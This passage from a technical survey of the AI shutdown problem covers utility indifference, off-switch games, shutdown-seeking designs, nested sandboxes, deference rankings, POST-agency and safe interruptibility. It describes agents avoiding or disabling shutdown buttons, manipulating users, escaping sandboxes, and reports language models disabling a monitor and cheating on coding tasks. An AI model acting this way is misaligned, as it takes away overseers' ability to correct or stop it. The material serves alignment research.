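Subtracting U₁ and adding U₀ makes the two averages equal. He calculates both averages separately for each possible history up to the event, so the correction changes as the AI's prospects change. He then proves that, before the event, the AI's decisions don't depend on how likely the explosion is. The designer needs access to u but doesn't have to understand it.

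Armstrong would rather tie the correction to something like a quantum measurement than to an event the AI might predict. If the AI became certain that the explosives would go off, U₀ would be an average over worlds the AI considered impossible, and calculating that average would mean dividing zero by zero.

Soares and colleagues adapt the method to a button. Their agent takes an action a₁, sees whether anyone has pressed the button, then acts again. It has a normal utility function U_N for when nobody presses and a shutdown utility function U_S for when somebody does. After a press it also receives a correction:

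f(a₁) = E[U_N | no press; a₁] − E[U_S | press; a₁]

The correction gives the agent the utility it would have expected without a press, minus the utility it expects from shutting down. It depends on the agent's first action but not its second, so after a press the agent still takes the action that maximises U_S, which is to shut down. Soares and colleagues prove that the agent will not give up any U_N to change the chance of a press.

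*Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* (Armstrong, 2015) uses an indifferent agent to address a related problem, in which an agent that learns its values from people has a motive to manipulate what they teach it. *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) extends the approach to any planned change of reward function. In its example, a robot at a concert gives wristbands to people it judges to be over 18, and later serves drinks at the bar. It loses 1 if it asks for ID or if a human spot check finds a mistake, and gains 1 for serving someone with a wristband. The robot gets about 0.50 per customer if it judges by appearance, but 0.99 if it gives everyone a wristband, because it can then sell more drinks.

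When the robot finishes the door job, Armstrong and O'Rourke switch it to its bar reward and give it a one-off corrective reward. This equals the total it could have expected under the old reward function minus the total it now expects under the new one. Extra wristbands raise the reward it expects at the bar but lower the corrective reward by the same amount, so the robot goes back to judging by appearance. They prove that an agent corrected this way acts optimally for the old reward function before the switch and for the new one afterwards. If the new reward function gives nothing at all, as after a shutdown, the corrective reward is V.

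### Why an indifferent agent neglects its button

An agent that gains nothing by preventing a press also gains nothing by keeping a press possible. If the wire to the button in the hall came loose, mending it would take the coffee robot a move and change only the chance of a press, so an indifferent robot would leave it loose.

Soares and colleagues give a more serious example, in which an agent writes software to control heavy machinery on a building site. It can write software that stops the machines when someone presses the agent's button, or software that keeps them running. Suppose the second kind is very slightly more efficient, and that machines running on after a press would be a disaster according to U_S:

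| | Machines stop | Machines keep running |
|---|---|---|
| Value if nobody presses | 100 | 100.01 |
| Value after a press, before the correction | 0 | −1,000 |
| Correction | 100 | 1,100.01 |
| Value after a press, with the correction | 100 | 100.01 |

The agent writes the software that keeps the machines running. If it makes the outcome after a press worse by 1,000, the correction rises by 1,000, so the agent ignores the damage. Soares and colleagues prove that this happens however small the gain in efficiency and however bad the result of a press. They say Armstrong's own version avoids this failure but still makes agents act as if they held false beliefs, and so take bad gambles.

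The agent has no reason to protect the correction itself, either. Armstrong and O'Rourke point out that it would expect neither to gain nor to lose by deleting its corrective payment, and they suggest making the payment slightly larger to give it a reason to keep it. Armstrong had expected a self-improving AI to keep its correction in most cases, but he warned that it might defeat the correction's purpose in other ways, such as by assigning more utility to rebellion in worlds where the detonation event never occurs.

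Soares and colleagues also describe an agent that arranges to press its own button after bad news. The agent gets 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails, so its expected value from just watching the coin is 5. It can instead build an arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. The button then stays unpressed only if the coin lands heads, so the expected value without a press is 10. The correction also gives the agent 10 after a press, so its expected value from building the arm is 10.

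In the routing condition, V is 0 when the arm presses the button, while C is 10. With q at one half, the left side is −5, so the agent would give up as much as 5 to have the arm. Payment equal to the *average* value of continuing isn't enough when the cases with a press are worse than average. An agent that couldn't reach its own button might commit itself to destructive action after every disappointment so that people would press the button.

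Arbital's *Utility indifference* describes several attempts to repair this. One has the agent treat the chance of a press as fixed, say at 25%. If an asteroid is 99% likely to hit the Earth, this agent can commit to pressing the button if and only if the asteroid hits, and it will then calculate the chance of a hit as 25%. It could "win" the lottery in the same way, by committing to press the button whenever its ticket loses.

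Chris Olah and Jessica Taylor proposed looking for an action that is still best when the fixed figure is set to the true chance of a press given that action. There may be no such action in the asteroid case. Committing to press after a hit makes the true chance of a press 99%, which makes it better to press after a miss. Switching to that lowers the chance to 1%, which makes the original commitment better again. The full version of the proposal tells the agent to ignore whatever causes the press, but Arbital suggests that such an agent might then consider the actual world almost impossible.

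Armstrong and O'Rourke instead base the reward on something the agent can't influence. The robot at the concert could be rewarded for serving people who *would* have had a wristband if it had checked everyone's ID. Handing out extra wristbands wouldn't change that. With a button, the reward would depend on whether people would have pressed it if the agent had followed some default policy, so the agent would have no reason to build the arm. But they note that this method doesn't suit designers who want people to have actual control, because the reward depends on the imagined event and not the real one. Another of their methods uses real events outside the agent's control, such as the random ID checks, so it works only when suitable events are available.

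### Indifference at every step

In Figure 7, the compensation is 0.01 too small to match what the agent could get by avoiding the button. Carey considers raising it to the value of the best path on which nobody shuts the agent down. The faulty agent would then expect 28.01 whether it takes the detour or goes to the button state and stops there.

The compensated agent has no preference between taking the detour and going to the button state. Carey objects that the best action is often undefined for an agent kept exactly indifferent. If the faulty agent happens to take the detour, a human with θ = 1 loses 50, and if a sound agent happens to go to the button state, it shuts itself down and a human with θ = 0 gets nothing. A real agent would also have to estimate the values of the two actions, and a tiny error in either estimate would determine which one it takes.

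In a footnote, Carey asks whether the human could break the ties, and in this game she can. A human with θ = 0 orders the detour and gets 2 from either kind of agent. A human with θ = 1 orders the path through the button state, then presses and gets 0. Her average is 1, so she wins this game, which she lost in Figure 7.

Carey objects that the agent would be indifferent in every button state and anywhere else its actions could change the chance of a shutdown, so it would have to follow the operator's orders there. This would defeat the purpose of giving it autonomy. How serious the problem is depends on the job. A delivery robot with one button in one hall could still find its own way around the rest of the building. But if people can switch an agent off at any time, nearly all its actions affect the chance of a shutdown, so somebody would have to direct nearly all of them. Carey leaves the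 problem unresolved.

Hudson's corrigibility transformation comes closer to a working scheme. It first lets the agent refuse a shutdown request without losing any reward, so the agent has no reason to give up reward to prevent requests. It then rewards each action with the value the action would have if the agent refused all requests, and adds a small bonus δ for accepting them. The agent receives this reward when it chooses the action and gives no weight to later rewards, so a shutdown can't take away any reward it values.

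For Carey's faulty agent, going through the button state would be worth 28 + δ if it accepted a press and 28 if it refused. The detour would be worth 28 − k + δ, because an agent on the detour can collect the bonus by accepting requests that never come. The agent therefore goes through the button state if the detour reduces its reward, as in Figure 6, and avoids the button if the detour increases its reward, as in Figure 7. Hudson acknowledges in a footnote that the method doesn't discourage an agent from preventing requests when doing so loses no reward, and advises designers to make sure that disrupting the shutdown channel always loses the agent some reward.

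In a gridworld, Hudson's agent usually went to its target and accepted shutdown on the way, which agents trained by the other methods almost never did. Hudson also tested three language models on coding tasks that they could pass only by cheating, and told them that a monitor would shut them down if their reasoning showed that they intended to cheat. When told that they could disable the monitor, the models did so 73% of the time. Writing the transformed goal into the prompt reduced this to 1%. The models still tried to cheat about 92% of the time, so the change affected how they treated the monitor but not whether they did the job honestly.

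### Agents that want to be shut down

In *Shutdown-seeking AI*, Goldstein and Robinson (2024) defend a design that deliberately sets C above V by giving the AI a single final goal of being shut down. In Carey's Figure 5, such an agent stops before it does any work, so they propose putting the button out of its reach. For example, the operators could lock the button in a safe that only a skilled hacker could open, and let the AI shut down once it has done enough for them. The AI would then work to be shut down, unless it had learned to hack, in which case it would open the safe and switch itself off.

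Goldstein and Robinson think the goal of being shut down is easier to specify than human flourishing. A designer could define shutdown as computer use falling below some threshold and reward the AI in training each time this happens. They also think an AI can finish pursuing this goal. An AI that wants to make a thousand paperclips can never be certain that it has succeeded, so it may keep counting them or making spares, whereas an AI that has shut down does nothing more. They think the precise balance that utility indifference needs would be considerably harder to train.

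The main objection is that people switch off machines that misbehave, so misbehaving may be the quickest way to get switched off. Goldstein and Robinson reply that this is a fault in the AI's environment that designers can correct. If an AI that should be drawing cute animals starts producing disturbing pictures, its operators can shut it down and change the set-up before trying again. They could also respond to misconduct with a "slow shutdown", which leaves the AI running with too little computing power to cause trouble or speed up its own shutdown.

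Suppose an AI gets a reward of 100 for being off, minus 1 for every hour it has to wait. If it works honestly for three hours and is then switched off, it gets 97. If it alarms its operators into switching it off at once, it gets almost 100. But if the operators respond to misconduct with a slow shutdown that takes ten hours, the AI gets only 90, so it does better to work. This should deter an AI whose bad behaviour ends when its computing power drops. The deterrent is less convincing for an AI that could first start another harmful process, set to run until the AI is fully off, because the operators would then have a strong reason to switch it off at once.

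An AI might also take drastic steps to make sure its shutdown succeeds, such as disempowering people first if it feared that a failed attempt would be its last. Goldstein and Robinson reply that people might block such a plan, so a straightforward attempt would be more reliable. If a straightforward attempt works 99.9% of the time, a takeover makes sense only if it is even more reliable. People who noticed the plan could also let the AI shut down. Their argument is weaker for an AI that is far more capable than the people around it, or one that wants to stay off permanently and knows that people could restart it. Goldstein and Robinson also warn that an AI that regards all its copies as itself might try to destroy the world to make sure they all shut down.

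They accept that their AI may not be corrigible in the wider sense, since it might resist having its shutdown goal removed. They are less worried about sub-agents, arguing that an AI that builds another AI faces the same risks as a human designer and so would have the same reasons to make its creation seek shutdown. Seeking shutdown still breaks Carey's third requirement, that an agent should have no incentive to press its own button. Thorstad drops that requirement from his version of the shutdown problem because he doesn't assume that it is bad for an agent to encourage shutdown when its actions would lead to catastrophe. That case is narrower than one in which the agent always seeks shutdown.

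Conitzer makes shutdown the AI's primary goal and useful work a secondary goal, which it pursues if it can't shut down. He puts the AI inside two nested sandboxes, or barriers between it and the rest of the world, with a simple shutdown button between them. The outer sandbox is as strong as possible, while the inner one is weak enough that any worrying ability would get the AI through it. For example, the AI could escape the inner sandbox by visiting a certain public website, or by solving puzzles that involve working out what other people are thinking but are easier than manipulating a real person.

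He worries that an AI might shut itself down by blowing up the world, or might find a way to press the button that leaves it running. He therefore suggests the goal "to press the button and thereby shut itself down". The AI might also waste time looking for a way out, though he thinks designers could make giving up after a short search its best option. Or it might work well for years and then escape once people depended on it. To make this less likely, he would use puzzles that an AI solves either immediately or never.

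Conitzer also sets out assumptions under which nobody would ever create a dangerous AI. Every dangerous combination of abilities must have a weaker version that is enough to escape the inner sandbox. Developers must test an AI at that intermediate level before they build anything stronger, and the AI must press the button immediately. Developers must then stop building stronger systems. Conitzer calls these assumptions rather strong, and the last one depends on the developers. After a shutdown, they might keep strengthening the inner sandbox and restarting the AI until it could do harm before reaching the button.

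## The view that shutdown must not depend on the reward being right

The proposals so far try to give the agent good reasons to accept shutdown, by making it uncertain about its goal or by rewarding it for stopping. Carey thinks a shutdown button should still work when the reward function, the prior or the agent's way of classifying actions contains a serious error.

He doesn't expect uncertainty to achieve this. An agent whose only safeguard was its uncertainty would have to be uncertain about everything that could matter. Its programmers' approximations of Bayesian reasoning would also have to be free of bugs and let the agent learn whatever turned out to be important in unforeseen situations.

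### A small verified module

Carey would rather have a shutdown module small and simple enough for people to verify its code rigorously. He sets three requirements for the agent around it, which should hold even if much of the rest is wrong:

1. The module watches for shutdown commands and can override the agent's actions.
2. The agent has no incentive to remove, damage or ignore the module.
3. The agent has some small incentive to keep the module.

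An override meets only the first requirement. The faulty agent in the fourth game has an override but still goes around the button. Engineers could correctly prove that the override stops the machine whenever a command arrives, but a human with θ = 1 would still lose 50 because her command never arrives.

The other two requirements are about incentives, so the routing condition can express them. For every way of escaping the module, the second requires q·E[V − C | press] to be at most k, and the third requires it to be less than k. The module's code can't guarantee either, because the agent's values for q, V, C and k come from the part of the system that may be wrong. Carey thinks it is quite feasible to describe a system in the CIRL framework that meets all three requirements, but he doesn't describe one.

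Better hardware would leave the robot fewer ways to avoid shutdown. If the coffee robot carried a radio receiver instead of relying on a button in the hall, every room with reception would be a button state, and the robot could no longer avoid those states by taking the back stairs. It would still have the same incentive to avoid shutdown, though, and could look for a room without reception or a way to break the receiver.

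Safeguards differ in how much has to be right for them to work, and in how easily people can check it. A few lines of code that cut the power to a motor are much easier to check than a formula for everything a person wants. Value learning needs the formula, the prior and the model of human error to be at least roughly right. Compensation tolerates a wrong formula, but only if the agent can't get more reward by taking the detour. These differences weaken the objection that it is unfair to fault value learning for failing when its reward function has a wrong sign. The objection rests on the fact that any safeguard fails if somebody implements it wrongly, and a wrong sign in the shutdown module would be just as bad. Carey grants that some part of the system must work before any button can.

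### Obedience, vigilance and caution

Carey and Everitt define what a good shutdown arrangement should achieve without specifying the agent's reward function. Their example is a chatbot trained to maximise the time a user spends talking to it. It can steer the conversation so that the user doesn't ask it to stop, and if the user does ask, it can open a new window and carry on. In their model, the agent acts, the human decides whether to request shutdown, and the agent acts again. Shutdown counts as successful only if any sub-agents stop as well.

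They call an agent *shutdown instructable* if it is obedient, ensures that the human is vigilant, and is cautious. As before, an obedient agent stops when the human asks, and a vigilant human asks whenever letting the agent proceed would be worse for her than stopping it. Caution means that shutting the agent down would leave her, on average, at or above a neutral level, which they set at zero. Without this condition, an agent could avoid shutdown by making itself indispensable. For instance, if it had taken over a hospital's power supply, a vigilant human might never ask it to stop.

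They prove that a shutdown instructable agent gives the human an expected utility of at least zero. Whenever proceeding would be worse for her than stopping, she asks the agent to stop and it does, so it proceeds only when that is at least as good for her. She therefore does at least as well as if the agent always stopped, and caution guarantees that always stopping has an expected utility of at least zero. The proof doesn't depend on the agent's reward function, so it would hold even if that function had the wrong sign.

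Obedience has a strict and a weak definition. The strict one requires the agent to shut down if asked in any situation, including those where nobody would ask. The weak one counts only requests that people actually make. The faulty agent meets the weak definition on the detour because nobody there can request shutdown, but it fails the strict one because a request there couldn't stop it. Records of a machine in ordinary use would show only weak obedience.

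An agent could also stop at the right times without following instructions, which Carey and Everitt call *shutdown alignment*. For example, the chatbot would stop exactly when it should if it manipulated its user into asking for the opposite of what she wants, then did the opposite of what she asked. But if she came to care only about being obeyed, this policy would give her −1, while shutdown would give her 0. Carey and Everitt prove that an agent is obedient and ensures vigilance if and only if its user does at least as well with it as with shutdown under every change in her preferences and behaviour that leaves her vigilant.

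Their Proposition 18 gives four conditions under which a CIRL agent is shutdown aligned:

1. The agent knows from its observations what the human values.
2. Its decision to shut down or continue always takes effect.
3. The human never requests shutdown when continuing would be better for her.
4. The agent knows everything the human saw when she decided.

A single mistaken press breaks the third condition, so the guarantee doesn't cover a human who slips even once in 400 visits to the button state. Carey's fourth game also breaks the second, since the agent can't shut down outside the button state. The faulty agent breaks the first as well, because it can't learn from any observation that the main task can leave the human 50 worse off. The guarantee applies only when all four conditions hold. They are sufficient but not necessary, since the correct agent in the same game went through the button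 state even though it expected the human to slip.

Carey and Everitt also offer an algorithm that maximises any reward function subject to obedience, vigilance and caution. It works by definition if any policy meets all three constraints. But vigilance and caution depend on what is actually good for the human, so the designer would have to supply the human's true utility function, and could then tell the agent to maximise that function instead.

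They acknowledge this and suggest substitutes that need less. An agent could explain the consequences of its plans, or AI advisers could debate them, so that the human is more likely to notice when she should stop the agent. Penalties for large or irreversible effects could encourage caution. Obedience doesn't require knowledge of her values, but it does require a definition of shutdown, because cutting the power to a system that runs an electricity network, for instance, could be dangerous.

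### Ranking deference above the task

Nayebi tries to avoid relying on the human's utility function by scoring the agent's deference separately from its task. Nayebi first proves that if an agent maximises the discounted sum of a single reward, no reward function can meet all five of Soares and colleagues' conditions in every problem of a certain kind. In these problems, the agent can take an off action, which gives it 0 for ever, or another action that replaces all its later rewards with a constant more than twice as large as any reward it could otherwise earn. Some states that people consider catastrophic also give it a positive reward.

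One assumption is that the agent won't switch itself off when continuing is worth more. Another is that rewriting its reward is worth more than any task. These assumptions are strong, since an agent that can give itself a large permanent reward will naturally tend to stay on. But the assumption about catastrophes describes Carey's faulty agent well, because R2 gives it a reward of 54 for an outcome in which the human loses 50.

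Nayebi's remedy is to give the agent five scores, in this order of importance:

1. Deference: +1 for waiting for the human's approval, and −1 for acting without it or switching itself off.
2. Switch access: a penalty for changing the chance that the off switch works.
3. Truthfulness: +1 if everything the agent says is true, and −1 otherwise.
4. Low impact: a penalty for changing how well a range of other goals could be achieved.
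5. The task itself, with a limit on how large this score can be.

The agent maximises a single number, a weighted sum of the five, and the weights are far enough apart that no gain on the task can make up for failing to wait.

Suppose the task score must stay between −54 and 54, where 54 is the largest reward under R2. Weights of 240, 150, 120, 110 and 1 would satisfy Nayebi's inequalities if an irreversible action incurred the full low-impact penalty. Acting without approval would then lower the deference part of the total by 480 and raise the task part by at most 108, so the faulty agent would wait even though its task score has the wrong sign.

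If the faulty term were 5,200θ, the task could outweigh everything else, so the designers would need to cap the task score. A cap is easy to write and check, and it doesn't require them to know what the human wants.

However, the deference score has to be right, because the agent would lose by waiting if the score had the wrong sign. Nayebi proves that the chance of a violation rises at most in proportion to the errors in the agent's scores and planning, which is reassuring about small errors but not about a reversed sign. For language models, Nayebi suggests measuring deference by the probability the model gives to a stop token, and truthfulness by the model's factual accuracy. Both are easier to measure than human welfare, but a model could score well on these measures without being deferential or truthful.

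Nayebi also shows why designers can't just verify the whole agent. For any computer program, one can build an agent that misbehaves if and only if the program halts. A method that could always tell whether an agent will ever misbehave would then solve the halting problem, which no program can do. Designers can check an agent over a fixed number of steps. They can also check a short piece of code with simple behaviour, which is a reason to keep the part that must work small.

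### The ranking applied to the detour

In the off-switch game, the detour counts as acting without approval, so the ranking rules it out. In Carey's fourth game, the agent takes the detour from a state where the human can't order shutdown. The agent can't wait for her approval there, so both routes get the same deference score.

The switch-access score then favours the wrong route, because it penalises any *change* in the chance that the switch works. This chance is 0 at the start, where she can't order shutdown. It rises to 1 if the agent enters the button state and stays at 0 if it takes the detour. The agent would therefore lose 150 by entering the button state, where she can stop it, and nothing by taking the detour. Waiting for her approval later wouldn't make up for this loss, because Nayebi's multi-step theorem assumes that the agent gives very little weight to the future. If the two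 routes have otherwise similar side effects, the agent takes the detour.

Penalising only a fall in the chance that the switch works would not fix the score, because the detour would still incur no penalty, while the route through the button state would incur one when the agent leaves that state for the last step. Rewarding the agent instead for being where the switch works would make the coffee robot go to the hall and stay there, because the kitchen has no button and access to the switch outranks coffee.

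Nayebi's games avoid the problem because the agent can ask for approval at every step. A human with θ = 1 could then refuse the detour before the agent set off. The guarantee is therefore better suited to a robot with a radio receiver that works everywhere than to one with a button on a wall. Ranking deference first gives the agent a strong enough reason to defer, but the designers still have to define deference so that it covers routes they haven't thought of.

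### No preference about the length of a run

Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, doubts that developers can reliably train agents never to resist shutdown, partly because what counts as resisting depends on complicated human preferences. For example, an agent is resisting if it avoids an early shutdown by manipulating its user, but not if it does so by satisfying her. He looks for a condition that is simpler to train and isn't defined in terms of buttons or human wishes.

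He starts from his first theorem. When an agent loses nothing by influencing the button, it reliably leaves the button alone only if it has no preference between what it expects with a press and what it expects without one.

A useful agent will rarely be in that position if its preferences are transitive and *complete*, which means that for any two options it either prefers one or values them exactly equally. Suppose a research machine can discover between 0 and 5 facts in either a short run or a long one, and prefers more facts to fewer in runs of the same length. There are 36 ways to pair a short run with a long one, and Thornley proves that the machine can lack a preference in at most six of them. For example, if it values a short run with three facts exactly as much as a long run with four, it must prefer a long run with five facts to that short run.

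Another of his theorems shows why losing reward may not deter a patient agent from avoiding shutdown. Suppose the machine prefers 101 facts tomorrow to 50 today, as any reasonably patient researcher would. Suppose also that a day without discoveries just before shutdown makes no difference to it. It would then rather discover nothing today and 101 facts tomorrow than discover 50 today and be shut down, so it would give up 50 facts to prevent the shutdown. In the routing condition, k is 50 and V − C is 101, so a machine that simply counts facts would make this sacrifice whenever it put the chance of a press above 50/101, or about one half. A more patient machine is more useful for long projects, but it will also give up more to avoid shutdown.

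Thornley proposes to give up completeness by having agents with preferences only between trajectories of the same length. He calls this condition POST (Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories). A trajectory is the agent's whole sequence of states and actions, and its length is the number of steps before shutdown. The agent has no preference between trajectories of different lengths, by which Thornley means that it picks between them at random.

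A person can have preferences like this about ice cream. She might choose at random between pistachio and mint, and also between pistachio and mint with chocolate chips, but always choose mint with chips over plain mint. If she valued pistachio and plain mint exactly equally, she would prefer mint with chips to pistachio. No improvement to either run, however large, gives a POST agent a preference between a short run and a long one.

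Philosophers have objected that someone with such preferences can be led through a series of trades and end up paying for something she could have had for free. Thornley replies that an agent can avoid this by making a plan and keeping to it. Some philosophers consider that irrational, but a designer only needs to know that the agent can do it.

This approach appeals to designers because it can work even if the agent's preferences within each length are badly wrong. Thornley gives the example of an agent that cares only about making paperclips. It wants as many as possible in a run of any given length, but it won't give up paperclips to make a longer run more likely.

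### What a neutral agent does at the detour

An agent seldom knows how long its run will last, so Thornley derives a rule for choices under uncertainty from POST and some further conditions. Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, state it precisely. If options X and Y both give some chance to each of the same lengths, the agent chooses X over Y whenever

Σ u(X | l) > Σ u(Y | l)

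Here u(X | l) is the expected utility of X given that the run has length l, and the sum is over all possible lengths. Ordinary expected utility multiplies each term by the probability of that length. Thornley's rule, Neutrality+, leaves out these probabilities, so the agent behaves as if it couldn't affect its chance of being shut down at any moment.

In Carey's fourth game, a run is short if somebody stops the agent and long if nobody does. The rule applies only if both routes can lead to both lengths, so we assume a tiny chance of a power cut on the detour. The faulty agent expects 0 from a short run and 28 from a long one, whichever route it takes, so the sum is 28 for both routes. The detour makes a short run less likely, but the sum doesn't include that probability, so the agent gains nothing by taking the detour.

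If the detour lowers the agent's reward by 0.01, the detour's sum falls to 27.99 and the agent goes through the button state, and it would do so even if the faulty term were 5,200θ. If the detour raises the reward by 0.01, its sum is 28.01 and the agent takes it every time. Neutrality therefore fails in the same case as exact compensation, which also couldn't stop an agent from taking a detour that slightly raised its reward.

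When the detour neither raises nor lowers the agent's reward, the rule doesn't determine whether the agent takes it. If the faulty agent decided by tossing a fair coin, a human with θ = 1 would lose 50 half the time, and her best average in the fourth game would rise from −1.05 to 0.20. She would then gain on average, but much less than the 1.45 she gets when the agent can't avoid the button.

All this assumes that the detour changes only the chance of a press. The rule leaves out the probability of each length but still uses what the length reveals about θ, which is an advantage for the correct agent. If the human orders the path through the button state and then doesn't press, θ is almost certainly 0, so the agent expects about 2.00 from a long run on that route and only 1.83 from one on the detour. This gives it a reason to stay where she can press the button, and exact compensation would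 remove that reason.

This is a serious weakness for a faulty agent with accurate records of human behaviour. Its records show that a human with θ = 1 nearly always presses the button. A long run through the button state therefore means θ is probably 0 and the task is worth only about 2.4 by R2. On the detour, a long run is still worth 28 on average. The agent would give up more than 25 to go around the button, almost as much as an ordinary maximiser with the same records would. Exact compensation doesn't have this weakness, because it gives the agent what the task is worth for each value of θ.

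Like the indifferent agent, a neutral agent can have a reason to build an arm that presses its button when a coin lands tails. Suppose heads is again worth 10 and tails 0, but heads has only a 10% chance, and people otherwise press the button at random. Without the arm, the agent expects 1 from the coin in a short run and 1 in a long run, so the sum is 2. With the arm, it expects 0 in a short run, because the coin landed tails, and 10 in a long run, because the coin landed heads, so the sum is 10. The agent should therefore build the arm according to the formula, even though the arm doesn't affect the coin and gets the agent shut down 90% of the time. Thornley argues that the rule keeps agents shutdownable, but it would need some further restriction in cases like this one.

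### Training agents to be neutral

Thornley and his co-authors train agents to satisfy POST with a reward function called DReST (Discounted Reward for Same-Length Trajectories). The agent plays the same small game many times and gets less reward for choosing a trajectory length it has already chosen often. It can't remember its earlier choices, so it can't alternate between lengths and does best by choosing a length at random.

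In the version that Cullen and colleagues use, collecting a coin of value c on the i-th run gives a reward of

λ^(a − (i − 1)/n) × c/m

where λ is a number below 1, a is how often the agent has already chosen this length, n is the number of lengths available, and m is the most it could collect in a run of this length. Suppose λ is 0.9, there are two lengths, and the agent has chosen the long one twice. On its third run, it gets 0.9 for collecting everything available in a long run and 1.11 for doing the same in a short one. An earlier proof shows that a policy that maximises this reward collects all it can within each length and chooses evenly between the lengths.

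*Towards Shutdownable Agents via Stochastic Choice* (Thornley, Roman and colleagues, 2025) found that simple agents could learn this behaviour in a gridworld. Cullen and colleagues tested whether it carries over to new situations. They trained neural-network agents on 976 small grids with walls, coins and a button that delays shutdown, then tested them on 200 grids with new layouts. They measured *usefulness*, the share of available coins an agent collects given the episode length it has chosen, and *neutrality*, which is highest when the agent is equally likely to choose each length.

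With two training algorithms, the agents scored 0.74 and 0.75 on usefulness and 0.75 and 0.77 on neutrality. They scored 11% and 18% higher on usefulness than agents trained simply to collect coins. Cullen and colleagues suspect that choosing at random kept the agents from fitting the training grids too closely. They also trained a language model on written versions of the game with five possible answers, and it scored 1.0 on usefulness and 0.96 on neutrality.

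In these grids, a perfectly neutral agent presses the shutdown-delaying button half the time. Pressing is one of two ways to play, so it is not in itself a sign of resistance. A more telling test is whether the agent will pay to change when it shuts down. *Towards shutdownable agents*, a later summary of the work, reports such a test in a setting unlike the training. On average, training reduced the probability of paying to influence shutdown from 0.62 to 0.30 for a Qwen model and from 0.42 to 0.23 for a Llama model. The share of prompts on which paying was the most likely choice fell from 59% to 1% for the Qwen model and from 53% to 0% for the Llama model.

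A fully neutral agent would never give anything up to avoid shutdown, so a probability of 0.30 is still far from what the theory requires. A system that always picked its most likely answer would almost never make that sacrifice, but one that sampled from its probabilities would still make it fairly often. The test does at least cover the case that matters for the detour, in which the agent has to choose whether to give something up to avoid shutdown.

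### Requests and lost performance

Thorstad questions whether designers need agents like this. He gives the example of his dog, which generally prefers eating something disgusting to leaving it, but prefers to drop it once told to. Thorstad argues that Thornley's first theorem describes only general preferences, since nobody in the model has asked the agent to shut down.

He therefore adds a step in which a human can request shutdown before the agent decides whether to interfere with its button. The request is evidence that continuing may be disastrous, so an agent that wants to avoid disaster may now prefer to stop. An agent that cares about respecting people's wishes may also no longer be indifferent between following the request and working against it. Anyone who thinks the agent would still resist has to explain why it would be so badly confused about human wishes, or care so little about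 them.

Carey's faulty agent is confused in this way, but only because Carey gave it a wrong sign. It treats a request to stop as a slip, so the request doesn't change its estimate of the task. Caring about requests for their own sake would help if the agent cared about them more than the task, as in Nayebi's ranking. But the human also has to be able to make the request before the agent chooses its route. If she can do so only in the hall, a robot that takes the back stairs never hears it. Thorstad's argument is therefore a good case for letting people request shutdown from anywhere and for training agents to respect such requests, but it helps much less with an agent that can choose whether to be asked.

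His other objection is that neutral agents give up too much performance. He compares them to a taxpayer who reasons that, whether or not he goes to jail for not paying his taxes, he would rather have kept the money. The taxpayer ignores that paying makes jail less likely. Similarly, a neutral agent does as well as it can in a run of each length, but ignores that it could make a longer run more likely.

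In one of Cullen and colleagues' written games, the agent can collect a coin worth 2, or delay its shutdown and collect one worth 4. An ordinary agent takes the 4. A neutral agent chooses each option half the time and averages 3, but still gets a perfect usefulness score because the score only compares what it collected with what was available in a run of the length it chose. If the larger coin were worth 400, the neutral agent would average 201, and Thorstad points out that the loss has no upper limit. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that counting total coins would better match the ordinary meaning of usefulness. They don't use that measure because an agent could score well on it only by preferring longer runs.

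The loss would be easy to notice in the coffee robot. If running out of battery counts as shutdown, a neutral robot has no reason to spend a move plugging itself in. Its owner could plug it in, or its designers could reward it for charging. But charging makes an early shutdown less likely, so rewarding it would create a detour that earns a small reward, and a neutral agent takes such detours.

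## Whether trained agents avoid interruption

The agents in the games so far all plan. Carey's faulty agent has a model of where each action leads and how often the human makes mistakes, so it can calculate its expected loss from the button before it acts. Most reinforcement learning agents start without such a model. They try actions, observe the reward and adjust their estimates a little each time. Whether they learn to avoid a person who stops them depends on how they adjust those estimates.

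### Learning from an interruption

*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) gives the example of a warehouse robot that can sort boxes indoors or fetch more important ones from outside. It rains half the time, and if the robot is outside when it rains, a person has to shut it down and carry it in. If the robot treats these interventions as part of its job, it has more reason to stay indoors, which nobody intended.

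In their model, pressing the button replaces the agent's own action with one from an "interruption policy", such as standing still or backing away from a cliff. The agent then carries on. An agent is *safely interruptible* if it learns to act as though nobody will ever interrupt it again, however often people have done so before.

Suppose that pressing the button while the coffee robot is in the hall sends it back to the charging room, where it can set out again. The robot's current value estimates are 8 for entering the hall and, once there, 9 for going on to the kitchen and 7 for turning back. The robot enters the hall, receives a reward of −1, and someone presses the button. It then moves its estimate for entering the hall a tenth of the way towards the sum of the reward it just received and the value of its next action.

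*Q-learning* takes the next action to be the best one available in the hall, whatever the robot actually did:

0.9 × 8 + 0.1 × (−1 + 9) = 8.0

*Sarsa* takes the action that the robot actually performed, which was turning back:

0.9 × 8 + 0.1 × (−1 + 7) = 7.8

If people send the robot back on half its visits, the Sarsa estimate settles at 6.5. The back stairs are worth 7, so the robot starts using them. The Q-learning estimate stays at 8, so that robot keeps walking into the hall, even though it averages only 6 per errand and would do better on the stairs.

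The Sarsa robot switches to the stairs when people send it back on more than a third of its visits. The routing condition gives the same threshold, since an interruption reduces the reward by 3 (the robot gets 6 from there instead of 9) and taking the stairs reduces it by 1. The robot learns this by averaging what happened to it, without modelling the human or calculating q. The Q-learning robot behaves as though q were 0.

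Sarsa learns from how often the button is actually pressed, so an agent trained with it on Carey's faulty reward would have the same strong reason to go around the button as the faulty agent with accurate records.

To prove that Sarsa is not safely interruptible, Orseau and Armstrong use an example in which the agent learns to avoid interruption. In the first of two states, the agent can take a reward of 0.9 and stay, or take 1 and move to the second state, where it can earn another 1. Each later reward counts half as much as the one before, so moving is worth 2 and staying is worth 1.8. But people can interrupt the agent in the second state, which reduces its reward there to 0. If they do this at least half the time, moving is worth at most 1.75, so the agent learns to stay in the first state, where nobody can interrupt it.

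Orseau and Armstrong remove the problem with a small change to Sarsa. Their version, Safe Sarsa, updates using an action drawn from the agent's own policy instead of the one the human imposed. They prove that both Safe Sarsa and ordinary Q-learning are safely interruptible.

### What the guarantee assumes

The proofs describe what happens in the limit. They assume a finite number of states, each reachable from every other, and an agent that keeps trying every action in every state. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) extends the idea to several agents that people can interrupt independently, and its result for Q-learning also depends on exploration.

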